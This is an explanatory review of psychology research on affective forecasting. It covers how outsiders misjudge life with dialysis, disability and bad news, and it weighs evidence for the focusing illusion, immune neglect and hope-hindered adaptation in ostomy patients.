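# Affective forecasting errors in outsiders' judgments of illness, poverty and loss

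## What do outsiders predict, and what do insiders report?

Affective forecasting means predicting how one's own or another person's feelings will respond to an event or condition. Patients do this when they choose between two operations, and judges do it when they set damages for a lost leg. Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared such forecasts with what people actually feel. People who have never lived with a serious illness, in poverty or after a great loss tend to expect such a life to feel worse than those living it say it does. Here, an outsider is someone who judges a condition without having lived with it. An insider is living with it now, and a former insider used to, like a kidney patient who has left dialysis after a successful transplant.

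Dialysis is one of the older cases. Most haemodialysis patients spend about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filters their blood, and they keep to a strict diet in between. Sackett and Torrance (1978), in *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public*, gave a random sample of the public scenarios describing the physical, social and emotional limits of various health states and how long each lasted. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, cite that work as finding that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people rated a dialysis patient's at 0.39. On such scales, 0 usually stands for being dead and 1 for full health.

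The size of the gap varies considerably between studies. *Techniques of Health Status Measurement using a Health Index* (1985) cites the same 1978 paper for the opposite point, that different groups of people do not generally give very different values. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, pooled published values for haemodialysis and found a mean of 0.566 among 997 patients and 0.526 among 1,121 healthy volunteers, a difference of only 0.04. The pooled values ranged from 0.39 to 0.81 for patients and from 0.32 to 0.678 for healthy volunteers. Most healthy volunteers in such studies were medical staff or students, who may picture dialysis better than a random sample of the public would, which could partly explain why the difference is so small. Across all the diseases in the review, patients still valued their own condition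 significantly higher than healthy people did, so the direction of the gap seems better established than its size.

### Forecast, feeling and impact bias

The 1978 figures show a disagreement, but not that anyone mispredicted a feeling. Sackett and Torrance describe them as utilities, meaning measures of how desirable a state is. To detect an affective forecasting error, a researcher needs both a forecast and a measurement of feeling, on the same scale.

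Riis and colleagues compared healthy people's predictions with dialysis patients' reports. They recruited 49 haemodialysis patients and matched each with a healthy person of the same race and sex and of similar age and education. The healthy participants read a scenario about a dialysis patient, imagined having been that patient for at least a year, and estimated what share of a typical week they would spend in each of five moods, from very pleasant (+2) to very unpleasant (−2). Their estimates averaged −0.38, while the patients' own mood, sampled over a week, averaged 0.70. The healthy group was therefore off by about one point on a scale four points wide, and predicted a negative average mood when the patients' was positive. That is unusual. In *Affective forecasting*, a review for the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research charity, Coleman (2022) notes that people generally predict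 very well whether an event will make someone feel good or bad.

Impact bias is psychologists' term for the general tendency to predict stronger or longer-lasting feelings than one turns out to have. Its size is the gap between the forecast and the measured feeling. The cleanest way to measure it is to follow the same people from forecast to event to report. Riis and colleagues compared two groups instead, so their result depends on how well the groups were matched and whether the scenario was fair. To check the scenario, they also had the patients estimate the mood of the person it described. The patients' answer (0.63) was almost the same as their estimate for a typical week of their own (0.61).

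Impact bias includes errors about how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, and a single measurement often cannot separate the two. Someone who wrongly predicts that a patient will be miserable after three years of dialysis may have overestimated the initial distress, or may have judged it correctly but expected it to fade too slowly. Patients in the Michigan study had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, and none for less than three months, so the study provides little evidence about the first weeks, when an outsider's gloomy forecast might be right. Errors about duration matter more for a permanent disability than for a two-month course of treatment, where intensity is nearly all that matters.

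Researchers attribute much of the error to people's failure to anticipate adaptation, the weakening of an emotional response to a lasting condition over time. They propose two main mechanisms. One is the focusing illusion, in which people overrate one feature of a life because they are focusing on it. The other is immune neglect, in which people fail to foresee how their own coping will soften a bad event.

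### Mood, life satisfaction and valuation

Studies in this field measure different things, and summaries of them often run the results together as "happiness" or "quality of life".

Researchers measure momentary mood by repeatedly asking people how they feel at that moment and averaging the answers. This avoids relying on memory, because people who look back on a stretch of time give too much weight to its peak and its end. In the Michigan study, each participant carried a handheld computer for seven days. It beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute stretch of the day (every two hours for the first seven pairs), and the participant tapped one of five buttons to rate their mood just before the beep. Further questions covered nine emotions, pain and tiredness. Patients answered 39 prompts on average and healthy participants 43. Patients' mood averaged 0.70 and healthy participants' 0.83,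 a difference that chance could easily produce. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.23, so the study may have missed a smaller one.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life on a numerical scale. Survey researchers usually measure it with one question, asked once. Riis and colleagues asked about it on the same device, at one prompt in ten. Participants rated how they felt about their life as a whole using seven buttons from −3 to +3. Patients averaged 1.1 and healthy participants 1.3, again too close to tell apart. Mood and life satisfaction gave similar results here, but they can differ. A man can be in a decent mood most of the time and still rate his life poorly because it is not the life he planned.

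A valuation is a judgment of how good or bad a condition is to live in, and researchers often infer it from what a person would give up to avoid the condition. It differs from a report of feeling, and people can value conditions they have never had. Researchers mainly use three methods. On a rating scale, the respondent marks a point on a line between death and full health. In a standard gamble, she states what chance of death she would accept for a cure. In a time trade-off, she states how many years of life she would give up for a cure. The time trade-off accounts for 40% of the 993 valuations that Morimoto and Fukui collected. Results depend on the method used. In one study in their review, moderate angina was valued at 0.718 on a rating scale and 0.832 by time trade-off. That difference is nearly three times the pooled gap between patients' and healthy people's valuations of dialysis,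 so a comparison between groups is of little use unless both groups answered by the same method.

### How a time trade-off works

Insiders can value their own health directly, but outsiders have to work from a description. In *Health state utilities associated with major clinical events*, researchers recruited Canadian adults through advertisements in Toronto, gave them cards describing life on dialysis and the medical events that can complicate it, and had them rank the cards before any trading began.

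The interviewer then offers a choice between two lives. One lasts *t* years in the condition and ends in death. The other lasts *x* years in full health, where *x* is shorter than *t*, and also ends in death. The interviewer varies *x* until the respondent has no preference between the two. Suppose a year in full health is worth 1, being dead is worth 0, and a year in the condition is worth some unknown amount *h*. If the two lives are equally good, then

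*t* × *h* = *x* × 1, and so *h* = *x* / *t*.

*Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration*, a review of research on a disease that damages central vision, gives the example of a person who expects to live 20 more years and would give up 10 of them for perfect health. That person values the condition at 10/20, or 0.5. Over the same 20 years, the patients' value of 0.56 in the 1978 comparison means giving up 8.8 years to escape dialysis, while the healthy people's value of 0.39 means giving up 12.2, or 3.4 more. Health economists multiply such values by years lived to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which they use to compare treatments. The arithmetic assumes that a year counts the same whether it comes soon or late.

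Some respondents think a condition is worse than death, so the interviewer must instead offer them a choice between dying at once and living *x* years in full health followed by the condition until year *t*. Setting the value of that life to zero gives *x* + *h* × (*t* − *x*) = 0, so *h* = *x* / (*x* − *t*), which is negative. If it takes 5 healthy years out of 20 to make the life worth accepting, the condition's value is −0.33. If it takes 15, the value is −3. Values for conditions better than death cannot exceed 1, but values for conditions worse than death have no lower limit, so Torrance, who pioneered the method, reported a fix that rescales the worst state to −1.

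The answers are fairly stable over time. Torrance tested the method in 1976 on a sample of Hamilton, Ontario, residents, on McMaster University graduates and on home dialysis patients. Participants found it easier than the standard gamble. When he retested one group a year later, the answers correlated at 0.62. Churchill, Morgan and Torrance (1984) found a correlation of 0.80 among kidney patients over six weeks. Either people's preferences change over time or the method is noisy, and in both cases a group's average is more reliable than any one person's answer.

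Insiders know the condition at first hand, but to trade years of life for health they must also picture full health, which they no longer have. Riis and colleagues asked their patients what mood they would be in if they had never had kidney disease. Their answers averaged 1.16, well above the 0.83 that the healthy participants reported. An insider's valuation therefore includes a forecast, which can also be wrong.

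### The argument for deferring to insiders

Coleman draws a practical lesson from the forecasting errors: researchers should ask people who have an illness how they feel, and stop relying on other people's intuitions about it. Many readers go a step further and conclude that insiders should also have the last word on how bad the illness is. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Outsiders mispredict how a condition feels.
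2. Insiders report accurately how it feels.
3. How a condition feels settles how good or bad it is.
4. So insiders' valuations should prevail.

Psychologists have tested step 1, the claim that outsiders mispredict feelings, most directly. The relevant studies, such as the dialysis study, compare forecasts with measured mood or life satisfaction. Their weak points are the wording of the forecast question and the matching of the groups. A gap between two groups' valuations, like the one from 1978, is at best indirect evidence for this claim.

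Testing whether insiders report their feelings accurately (step 2) requires checking their reports against something else. Riis and colleagues compared people's memories of their week with moods sampled during it. Patients recalled an average mood of 0.70, the same as their sampled average, whereas healthy participants recalled 0.60 when their sampled average was 0.83. That counts against the suspicion that patients exaggerate when looking back, perhaps to please the people who care for them. Riis and colleagues doubted that the results reflected scale recalibration, a change in what a person means by a point on the scale, but could not rule it out. A patient whose standards have dropped might press "very pleasant" for a feeling that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant", and would do so both in the samples and from memory, so comparing the two would not reveal the change.

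Mood measurements cannot establish that feelings determine how good or bad a condition is (step 3), because that is a claim about what matters in a life. Data can show whether people behave as if they believed it. Churchill and colleagues found that haemodialysis patients valued their own health at 0.57 on average, which amounts to giving up more than two fifths of their remaining years for a cure. Yet the Michigan patients' mood was close to that of healthy people. The samples come from different decades, so the comparison is loose, but there must be some reason why people in a fairly good mood would give up so many years to be rid of their condition. They may care about things other than mood, such as meaning, achievement and identity, all of which Riis and colleagues mention, and this would count against step 3. Or they may overestimate how much happier health would make them, which would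 cast doubt on insiders' valuations.

The conclusion (step 4) is about valuations, while the earlier steps are about feelings, so it also matters whether insiders' valuations come from what they know of their condition. *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status* reports an experiment in which dialysis patients gave higher values than students to the same hypothetical health states. If patients rate even imagined states more highly, first-hand knowledge of dialysis may not be the only reason they rate dialysis more highly.

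Whose values to use also depends on what the valuation is for. *Techniques of Health Status Measurement using a Health Index* suggests asking patients in a clinical trial, and informed members of the public when a study takes society's point of view. ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life Vary* (2014), a notice from a professional society for health economics, makes a similar distinction. It says that patients' values better reflect the experience of a health state, while the public's reflect a view of how a society should share out its resources. Someone could accept the first three steps and still think that the people whose money pays for the care should have a say in what it is worth.

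## Why does thinking about one feature of a life exaggerate its effect?

How good a life feels depends on many things at once, including work, friends, sleep, money and health. A question about one of them, such as "How happy would you be on dialysis?", draws attention to it, so people give it more weight in their answer than it has in the life itself. This error is called the focusing illusion, and an outsider can make it even while judging each feature correctly on its own.

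An example with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose people score their satisfaction with each part of life from −5 to +5. A kidney patient scores her health at −3 and everything else at +2, and over an ordinary week her health accounts for a tenth of how she feels. Her satisfaction with life as a whole is

0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.5.

With good health, also at +2, she would have scored 2, so the illness costs her half a point. Now an outsider forecasts her life satisfaction. He has all her scores right, but the question was about kidney disease, and he gives health a weight of 0.4:

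0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.

He predicts a loss of two points, four times the real loss. In general, if an illness lowers satisfaction with health by *d* points, the real loss in overall satisfaction is *w* × *d*, where *w* is the weight of health in overall satisfaction. The predicted loss is *v* × *d*, where *v* is the weight the forecaster gives health. The error is (*v* − *w*) × *d*, which here is (0.4 − 0.1) × 5 = 1.5 points.

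Someone gets *d* wrong by overestimating how much dialysis hurts or by failing to foresee that the patient will mind it less over time. Either mistake can inflate a forecast as much as a wrong weight can, so the focusing illusion is hard to isolate in an experiment.

### Students in California and the Midwest

Schkade and Kahneman (1998) named the illusion in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* and attributed it to a difference in attention between outsiders and the people they judge. People who have just become paraplegic think about it a great deal. Once the situation is familiar, they often think about other things, such as food or gossip, which is probably one way people adapt. An outsider imagining their lives keeps thinking about the paralysis, and may also picture *becoming* paralysed when the question is about *being* paralysed. In the example, *w* starts high and falls,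 but the outsider keeps using a value close to the starting one.

They tested the idea on a much milder difference than paralysis, that between living in the Midwest and living in Southern California. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American electricity industry body, funded the work, which began as an inquiry into how well people can predict how a changed climate would affect future generations. The participants were 1,993 undergraduates at two Midwestern universities (Michigan and Ohio State) and two in Southern California (Los Angeles and Irvine). Each rated satisfaction with life overall, from −5 to +5, and then with 11 aspects of life, including job prospects, social life and winter weather. Some students, chosen at random, answered for themselves. The others predicted the answers of a student at one of the other universities who shared their values and interests.

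Students in California and the Midwest who rated their own lives were equally satisfied. After adjusting for the campuses' different ethnic make-up, the gap was 0.01 points, around an average of 2.79. Californians were 2.35 points more satisfied with their climate and 4.03 points more satisfied with their winters. Students who rated someone else correctly expected a large gap in satisfaction with climate, but wrongly expected it to carry over to life as a whole. Midwesterners predicted that a Californian would be 0.57 points more satisfied with life than a Midwesterner, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64. If climate alone drove these forecasts, each point of satisfaction with the climate added between 0.18 and 0.26 points to predicted life satisfaction. In students' ratings of their own lives, it added practically nothing.

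Climate was not the only influence on the forecasts. Californians rated job prospects in their state nearly a point higher, but Californian students were no more satisfied with theirs than Midwesterners were. Both groups expected Californians to be much more satisfied with their cultural opportunities, but the actual difference was 0.10. These are mistakes about the features themselves, the *d* of the example. Schkade and Kahneman tested statistically which ratings could account for the predicted gap, and found that satisfaction with the climate and satisfaction with cultural opportunities both could. They interpreted the cultural result as another focusing effect, because museums get more attention when people imagine life in California than they do in a student's ordinary week. They also thought a halo effect was possible, in which a favorable view of California raises the rating of each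 of its features.

Students also rated how important each aspect was to well-being, from 1 to 5, which gives more direct evidence about weights. Those judging a student in the other region rated climate's importance at 3.28 on average, compared with 3.06 among those judging a student in their own region. The difference is in the predicted direction and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and people may not be able to report the weights they actually use.

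The study also did not follow anyone who moved. Students who dislike cold winters may have chosen their university accordingly, so equal satisfaction in the two regions would not prove that an unhappy Midwesterner has nothing to gain from moving to California. A study of student housing by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), which Coleman describes, avoids this problem because the university was about to assign its students to dormitories at random. The students expected the buildings' physical features, which differed a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social features, which differed little. Yet when asked directly, the same students said that the social features mattered more. So people may know roughly how much each feature matters and still fail to use that knowledge when a conspicuous difference catches their attention.

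### Football fans and their other plans

If people exaggerate a feature's effect because they give it too much weight, reminding them of everything else in their lives should correct the error. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this on American college football fans. They independently chose the name focalism for thinking too much about the event in question and too little about the other things that will happen. Immune neglect can explain only why people overestimate how long bad news will upset them, so the researchers needed another mechanism to explain why people also overestimate how long good news will please them.

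In their first study, 88 fans at two Virginia universities predicted, one to two months ahead, how happy they would be after a game between the two, both that day and on the days that followed. About half had first filled in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire that did not mention football. It asked how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class, studying and eating, on a date shortly after the game, and then what they would be doing in each hour of that day. For the three days after the game, these fans predicted smaller changes in their happiness than the other fans did, whether their team won or lost, and expected to think about the game less. The two groups' forecasts for game day hardly differed.

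To test whether the smaller predictions were more accurate, the researchers measured how fans felt. Over several weeks in 1997, students' happiness on a Monday or Tuesday was almost unrelated to Saturday's result. When some of them wrote down what they had been thinking about that day, three of 283 answers mentioned the game. In a third study, 27 students both made forecasts and reported their happiness the day after a win, on a nine-point scale. Those who had not listed their activities expected to be 1.43 points above their usual level and were 0.14 below it. Those who had listed them expected a rise of 0.08 and were 0.54 below. The average error was therefore 1.57 points in the first group and 0.62 in the second.

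This is the only one of the five studies that checked the forecasts of people who had listed their activities against how they later felt, and it is very small. A difference in error that large would turn up about one time in ten if the exercise did nothing. A more specific statistical test gave a clear result, but that result mostly reflects how high the other group's forecasts were. The evidence that listing activities makes forecasts more moderate is much firmer. Wilson and colleagues found the effect again for an imagined space disaster and for an imagined victory over Iraq. In the Iraq case, students who had first described a typical weekday predicted a rise of 1.08 points, and the rest predicted 2.16.

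The disaster study also helps to show why the exercise works. Some students rated a mixture of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, while others rated only neutral ones such as cooking. Both versions moderated the forecasts equally. It seems the students realised that they would have other things on their minds, as the focusing account requires. If they had instead been reasoning that pleasant activities would offset some of the grief, the neutral version should have had less effect.

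Wilson and colleagues thought that imagining an ordinary day might improve forecasts about football but do little for forecasts about major events, such as winning the lottery or becoming paralysed.

### Tests on illness and disability

Outsiders' judgments of illness look like an obvious case of the focusing illusion, but they may also reflect ignorance. *In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, says that most people asked about blindness answer as sighted people thinking about being unable to see. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students to estimate how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic thought bad moods were more common than good ones (43% to 32%), while those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods were more common (53% to 20%). This comparison cannot tell us whether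 the first group gave paraplegia too much weight or just lacked facts that a friend learns, such as how a paraplegic gets to work or what she can do unaided.

Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) ran a closer test in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*. They asked members of the public to rate the quality of life they would have with paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness, and had them think about how the condition would affect many areas of life. If outsiders rate disability too low because they think only of the disability, their ratings should rise after they consider the rest of life. Over three experiments, the researchers varied the conditions, the areas of life and the way people answered. Some participants rated the condition both before and after the exercise, others only after it. Ratings rose significantly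 in only one of ten versions of the questionnaire, and that rise was small. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such rise by chance more than one time in five.

*Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders* (Baron, Asch and colleagues, 2003) reports three web experiments in which people rated the severity of common disorders such as acne and arthritis. Those who had a disorder tended to rate it as less severe than those who did not. The researchers then had people rate separate attributes of each disorder and combined the answers in a weighted average, so that nobody had to consider everything at once. If the gap came from focusing on one feature, this method should have narrowed it, but if anything the gap widened. The researchers also tested whether people who have a disorder judge it against a different standard,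 but giving everyone a more precise point of comparison did not narrow the gap either. The gap varied in size between disorders, and for some it was reversed.

In their dialysis study, Riis and colleagues cited both papers as evidence that the focusing account is less plausible for health. All six researchers on that study had also worked on the 2003 paper, so this is not an independent assessment. Still, several of them had set out to test a hypothesis they took seriously, and they reported that it failed.

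A defender of the focusing account can object that Ubel and colleagues' exercise kept attention on paraplegia. It had people think about what paraplegia would do to each area of life, whereas Wilson and colleagues had students think about a day without mentioning football. A serious illness does affect most areas of life, so going through them may also bring up harms that the respondent had overlooked. In the invented example, suppose the exercise lowers the outsider's weight on health from 0.4 to 0.2 but also lowers his rating of the rest of the patient's life from 2 to 0.5. His forecast becomes 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, slightly worse than the original 0, although his weight on health is now much closer to the truth. Walsh (2009), in *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being*, a doctoral thesis at City University in London, interprets the 2001 experiments this way. By her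 account, the ratings became more extreme because the exercise had refocused people on the condition. Ubel and colleagues claim less in their abstract, saying only that they could not show that a focusing illusion contributed significantly.

The objection would be stronger if an exercise closer to Wilson's worked for illness, but the results conflict. Walsh reports that Ayton, Pott and Elwakili (2007) made forecasts about HIV less extreme by having people consider a day in the life of someone with the virus. In her own research on chronic conditions, she tried both a diary and a review of areas of life, and concluded that the existing methods did not reduce the bias. A new exercise, which encouraged people to consider the emotional impact of the event, did moderate their forecasts, and she judged the focusing illusion a plausible explanation after all. But considering an event's emotional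 impact does not obviously involve thinking about the rest of life, so this result is only weak support for the focusing account.

These studies are variations on the original experiments, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the California survey. Walsh also cites Lam and colleagues (2005), who did not find the effect in collectivist cultures, where people seem to focus less on the single event even without prompting. That matters because the research relies largely on North American students. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) still called focalism a "quite common source" of the impact bias, giving football and new cars as examples. The evidence is reasonably good for events of that size, and researchers have since extended the argument to income. For illness, most attempts to correct the excess weight people supposedly give it have left their forecasts as gloomy as before.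 The focusing illusion may still contribute, but nobody has measured how much.

Even if the illusion affects judgments of illness, its size should vary by condition. When people keep thinking about their condition, *w* stays high and outsiders have less room to exaggerate its effect. Coleman makes this point about depression, which often stays on the sufferer's mind more than many physical disabilities do. Outsiders might therefore overestimate how bad life with paraplegia is, but be roughly right about depression or even underestimate how bad it is.

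Outsiders still misjudge life on dialysis, but the doubts about focusing suggest that the error may have another cause. Walsh reports that Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) had more success when they asked people to predict how their experience of a condition would change over time, and that they came to find the failure to foresee adaptation a more convincing explanation.

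## Why do people fail to foresee their own recovery?

People recover from bad news partly because other things happen to them, and partly because they think about it in ways that make them feel better. They find reasons for what happened, see it in a better light, or turn their attention to things that reflect well on them. A man whose wife has left him, for example, may decide that they never suited each other. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) call the processes behind such thoughts the psychological immune system. People show immune neglect when they leave these processes out of a forecast of how they will feel.

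Gilbert and colleagues think people overlook their coping because it works best unnoticed. The husband's new opinion of his marriage comforts him only while he believes it. If a friend mentions the love letters he used to write, he may recognise the opinion as an excuse and lose the comfort. So people see little of their own coping and have little evidence of it when they predict how they will feel. The researchers also suggest, without testing it, that overlooking coping may have advantages. Someone who works out beforehand why not getting a job wouldn't matter may find that getting it doesn't matter much either, and a person who expected to get over any failure quickly might not try hard to avoid one.

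People learn little from experience about how well they recover, because they seldom make a forecast precise enough for events to contradict it and often misremember the forecasts they made. A patient who notices that an operation upset her less than she expected may conclude that the operation was milder than it sounded, and learn nothing about how well she copes. People also avoid what they dread, so they never find out how it would have affected them. People with claustrophobia predict their fear more accurately after a few rounds of predicting it and then entering a small space, but outsiders who imagine dialysis or paralysis get no such practice.

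### How immune neglect differs from the focusing illusion

In the earlier example of the invented kidney patient, illness lowers her life satisfaction by half a point. An outsider who gives health a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.1 predicts a loss of two points. Suppose she scored her health at −5 when she started dialysis, seven points below good health, but has since come to terms with her illness and now scores her health at −3. An outsider who gives health its true weight but doesn't foresee this change predicts a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 points. One who makes both mistakes predicts 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The errors multiply, and correcting only one of them still leaves the forecast too gloomy.

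The two accounts also lead to different predictions. If the focusing illusion is the cause, people should overestimate good feelings as well as bad ones, and reminding them of the rest of their lives should moderate their forecasts, as it did for the football fans. The illusion should cause little error, though, when a forecast covers only the next few minutes and nothing else happens in them. If immune neglect is the cause, the errors should occur only for bad events, because people work to repair a bad mood but seldom work to improve a good one. These errors should appear even within minutes, while the event is still on the person's mind. Forecasters should also overlook details that make an event easier or harder to explain away, which the focusing illusion gives no reason to expect.

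### Breakups, tenure and an election

Gilbert and colleagues report six studies. The first three compare forecasts with reports of general happiness on a seven-point scale. These comparisons can show that people overestimate how long bad feelings last, but not why.

In the first study, 532 students at the University of Texas at Austin gave complete answers about their love lives. The 194 who had never been through a breakup predicted that they would rate their happiness at 3.89 two months after one. The 36 who had broken up within the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42, slightly above the 5.27 reported by those who had never been through a breakup. Single students were much better at predicting how happy a relationship would make them. They expected 5.79 after six months together, and students in relationships of up to six months reported 5.91. These comparisons are between different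 people, and some of the students who had broken up had probably ended the relationship themselves.

In the second study, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. At the same university, 67 people whose tenure cases had been decided in the previous ten years reported how happy they were. Forecasters expected their happiness to average 3.42 over the first five years after a refusal, but the seven people in that position averaged 4.71. Their forecast for the next five years was closer, at 4.97 against an actual 5.23 among 13 people. They overestimated their happiness in the first five years after success, at 5.90 against an actual 5.24, and the statistical evidence for that error was about as strong as for the error about refusal. Immune neglect does not apply to good news, so something else must have contributed.

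The third study followed the same people from forecast to report. In 1994, when George W. Bush ran against Ann Richards for governor of Texas, the researchers questioned 57 voters as they left a polling station and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Richards's supporters rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day, expected 4.07 a month after a defeat, and reported 5.33. Bush's supporters expected 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Richards's supporters had also expected their opinion of Bush as a governor to stay at 2.93 out of 7, but it rose to 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so the change looks like coping rather than a response to his record. The sample is tiny, and the paper's text and table give different numbers of Richards's supporters, 10 in one and 15 in the other.

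Across the three studies, the overestimate was moderate for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) and close to zero for good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12). Gilbert and colleagues see this asymmetry as a sign of immune neglect, but they concede that people may have thought of the losses as bigger events than the gains. The wording may also have widened the gap, since only the forecasters' questions mentioned the event.

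### Bad news that people can or cannot explain away

Gilbert and colleagues tested the mechanism by staging bad news in the laboratory. Each experiment had one version that was easy to explain away and another that was hard to explain away. People who foresee their own coping should predict that the first version will hurt less. The forecasts covered only the next few minutes, so other events had no time to intervene, and the forecasters knew in detail what the bad news would be.

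In one experiment, some of the 73 students predicted how they would feel five minutes after learning that they belonged to the dullest of three personality types, and the others actually received this news. The news supposedly came from either a computer program or two experienced clinicians who had agreed on the verdict. The test concerns students with a high opinion of themselves, because those with a low opinion of themselves half expected the news and felt the same whichever source it came from.

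One study used a made-up newspaper article about a baby who suffocated when his playpen collapsed. In one version the babysitter had forgotten the safety lock and left him alone for an hour, and in the other nobody was at fault. The researchers reasoned that blaming someone helps readers keep believing that the world is fair and controllable. Of 143 women at the University of Virginia, 29 read an article, and the rest read summaries and predicted how an article would make them feel.

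In the last experiment, 91 women in Texas applied for a $25 job trying out products and were rejected, either by a single business student who had asked barely relevant questions or by three who had asked relevant ones and agreed unanimously. Half of the women had predicted beforehand how they would feel. The results follow, with the figures for the job taken ten minutes after the rejection.

| Bad news | Measure | Easy to explain away: predicted | Easy to explain away: reported | Hard to explain away: predicted | Hard to explain away: reported |
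|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull personality type | Happiness, 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 5.31 | 4.36 | 3.80 |
| Article about a baby's death | Rise in fear and worry, nine-point scale | 2.21 | 0.12 | 2.42 | 1.34 |
| Rejection for a job | Fall in happiness, ten-point scale | 1.90 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.26 |

In every row of the table, people felt better when the news was easy to explain away, and no group of forecasters clearly predicted this. The personality forecasts differed in the opposite direction, but the two groups had only five and eleven forecasters, so this could be chance. Misplaced attention cannot easily explain the pattern, so these experiments are the best evidence for immune neglect.

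The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference among the reports must be reliably larger than the difference among the forecasts, and it is not enough that the reports differ reliably while the forecasts do not. The results for the students with a high opinion of themselves met that standard, but for the article and the job, a gap between the two differences as large as the one observed would turn up by chance about one time in five. The two newspaper articles also differed in more than blame. The baby with the careless sitter had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, which may have made his death less upsetting to readers.

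Immune neglect also explains only part of the overestimate. The women who made forecasts predicted that rejection would lower their happiness by about 2.1 points. Immediately after the rejection, before coping had had much time to work, they were only 0.40 to 0.68 points less happy than at the start, so most of the error was already present. Gilbert and colleagues claim only that immune neglect was one cause in these experiments, and that other mechanisms may have contributed.

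Hoerger (2012), in *Coping strategies and immune neglect in affective forecasting*, studied 325 American students who predicted in January how they would feel on Valentine's Day and reported their feelings that evening. The 237 without a date expected 5.26 on a nine-point scale and reported 6.34, while the 88 with a date expected 8.24 and reported 7.70. Eight raters scored how well each student had coped, based on the student's written account of the day. Coping correlated with actual feelings at up to 0.63, but with predicted feelings at no more than 0.15.

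Immune neglect predicts this for students without a date. But Hoerger found the same pattern among students with a date, whose forecasts were most over-optimistic when they coped badly, so people may also neglect coping when they forecast good events. His measure of coping is broad, however. Raters counted going out and making plans with friends as good coping, and an evening with friends is also one of the "other things" that people leave out of their forecasts under the focusing illusion. The study is good evidence that people fail to foresee how they will handle a day, but it separates immune neglect from the focusing illusion less cleanly than the laboratory experiments do.

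### Permanent and reversible ostomies

Losing an election or spending Valentine's Day alone is a minor trouble compared with a serious illness. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) studied patients who had just had an ostomy, an operation that brings the bowel out through the wall of the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can later reverse some ostomies, but others are permanent. The researchers suspected that hoping for a reversal would make it harder to adapt, so patients with permanent ostomies would become happier than those with reversible ones.

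Researchers approached 107 patients at the University of Michigan's medical center. Of these, 71 returned the first questionnaire and knew whether their ostomy was permanent (30 patients) or reversible (41). Patients rated their lives one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital, on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). Over the six months, ratings rose from 5.57 to 6.89 in the permanent group and fell from 5.80 to 5.29 in the reversible group. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, also rose in the permanent group, from 4.06 to 4.52, and fell in the reversible group, from 4.44 to 3.95. The reversible group's decline could be due to chance, so there is stronger evidence that these patients failed to improve while the others did. Symptoms such as leaking bags troubled both groups about equally.

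By six months, 37% of the patients had dropped out. The researchers also discarded the later scores of patients who had already had their ostomies reversed, 13 of them by the last questionnaire. That left 33 people with both first and last scores, 19 permanent and 14 reversible. The pattern held among them, with the permanent group rising from 5.32 to 6.89 on the ladder and the reversible group falling from 5.50 to 5.29. But those 14 were still waiting for an operation that others had already had. Some may have had complications or a postponement, which would lower their scores even if hope had no effect on adaptation.

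Patients could not ethically be assigned at random to a permanent or reversible ostomy. Anatomy mostly decides which kind a patient gets, so people who cope well are unlikely to have ended up in the permanent group by choice. But cancer was the reason for the operation in 18 of the 30 permanent cases and 7 of the 41 reversible ones, and relief at having a tumour removed might raise a patient's scores over the following months. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the cause of the operation, sex and symptoms, but no adjustment is very reliable with so few patients.

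Later research on ostomies gives mixed results. Lau, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ostomy Creation and Health‐Related Quality of Life in Colorectal Cancer*, followed 240 patients at five hospitals in Singapore for a year after surgery, 91 of them with an ostomy. All had cancer, which removes one weakness of the Michigan study. Patients with permanent and temporary ostomies mostly did not differ, though the permanent group scored lower on cognitive functioning. There were too few permanent cases to analyse changes over time. *Quality of Life of Vietnamese Ostomy Patients* also reports no significant difference, with average scores of 8.44 for 13 permanent cases and 8.23 for 74 temporary ones. Among the 189 people in *Quality of Life and Psychophysical Consequences in Individuals with Intestinal Stoma*, those with permanent ostomies reported a significantly higher quality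 of life than those with temporary ones. The 23 patients in *Patient-Reported Trajectories After Intestinal Stoma Formation* all had temporary ostomies, and their overall quality of life did not change significantly over six months, much like that of the reversible group in Michigan.

If the Michigan result is right, time alone does not produce adaptation. Both groups had lived with the same disability for the same period but differed in what they believed about the future. Smith and colleagues suggest several ways hope could interfere with adaptation. Accepting a loss hurts, so people may put it off while there is still a chance of reversing the loss. Adapting takes effort, which a reversal would make pointless. An uncertain situation is also harder to make sense of than a settled one. Patients who expect to get their old lives back may also keep comparing the present with them. This comparison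 could affect the scores even if both groups cope equally well, because patients who expect a reversal may imagine a better life at the top of the ladder.

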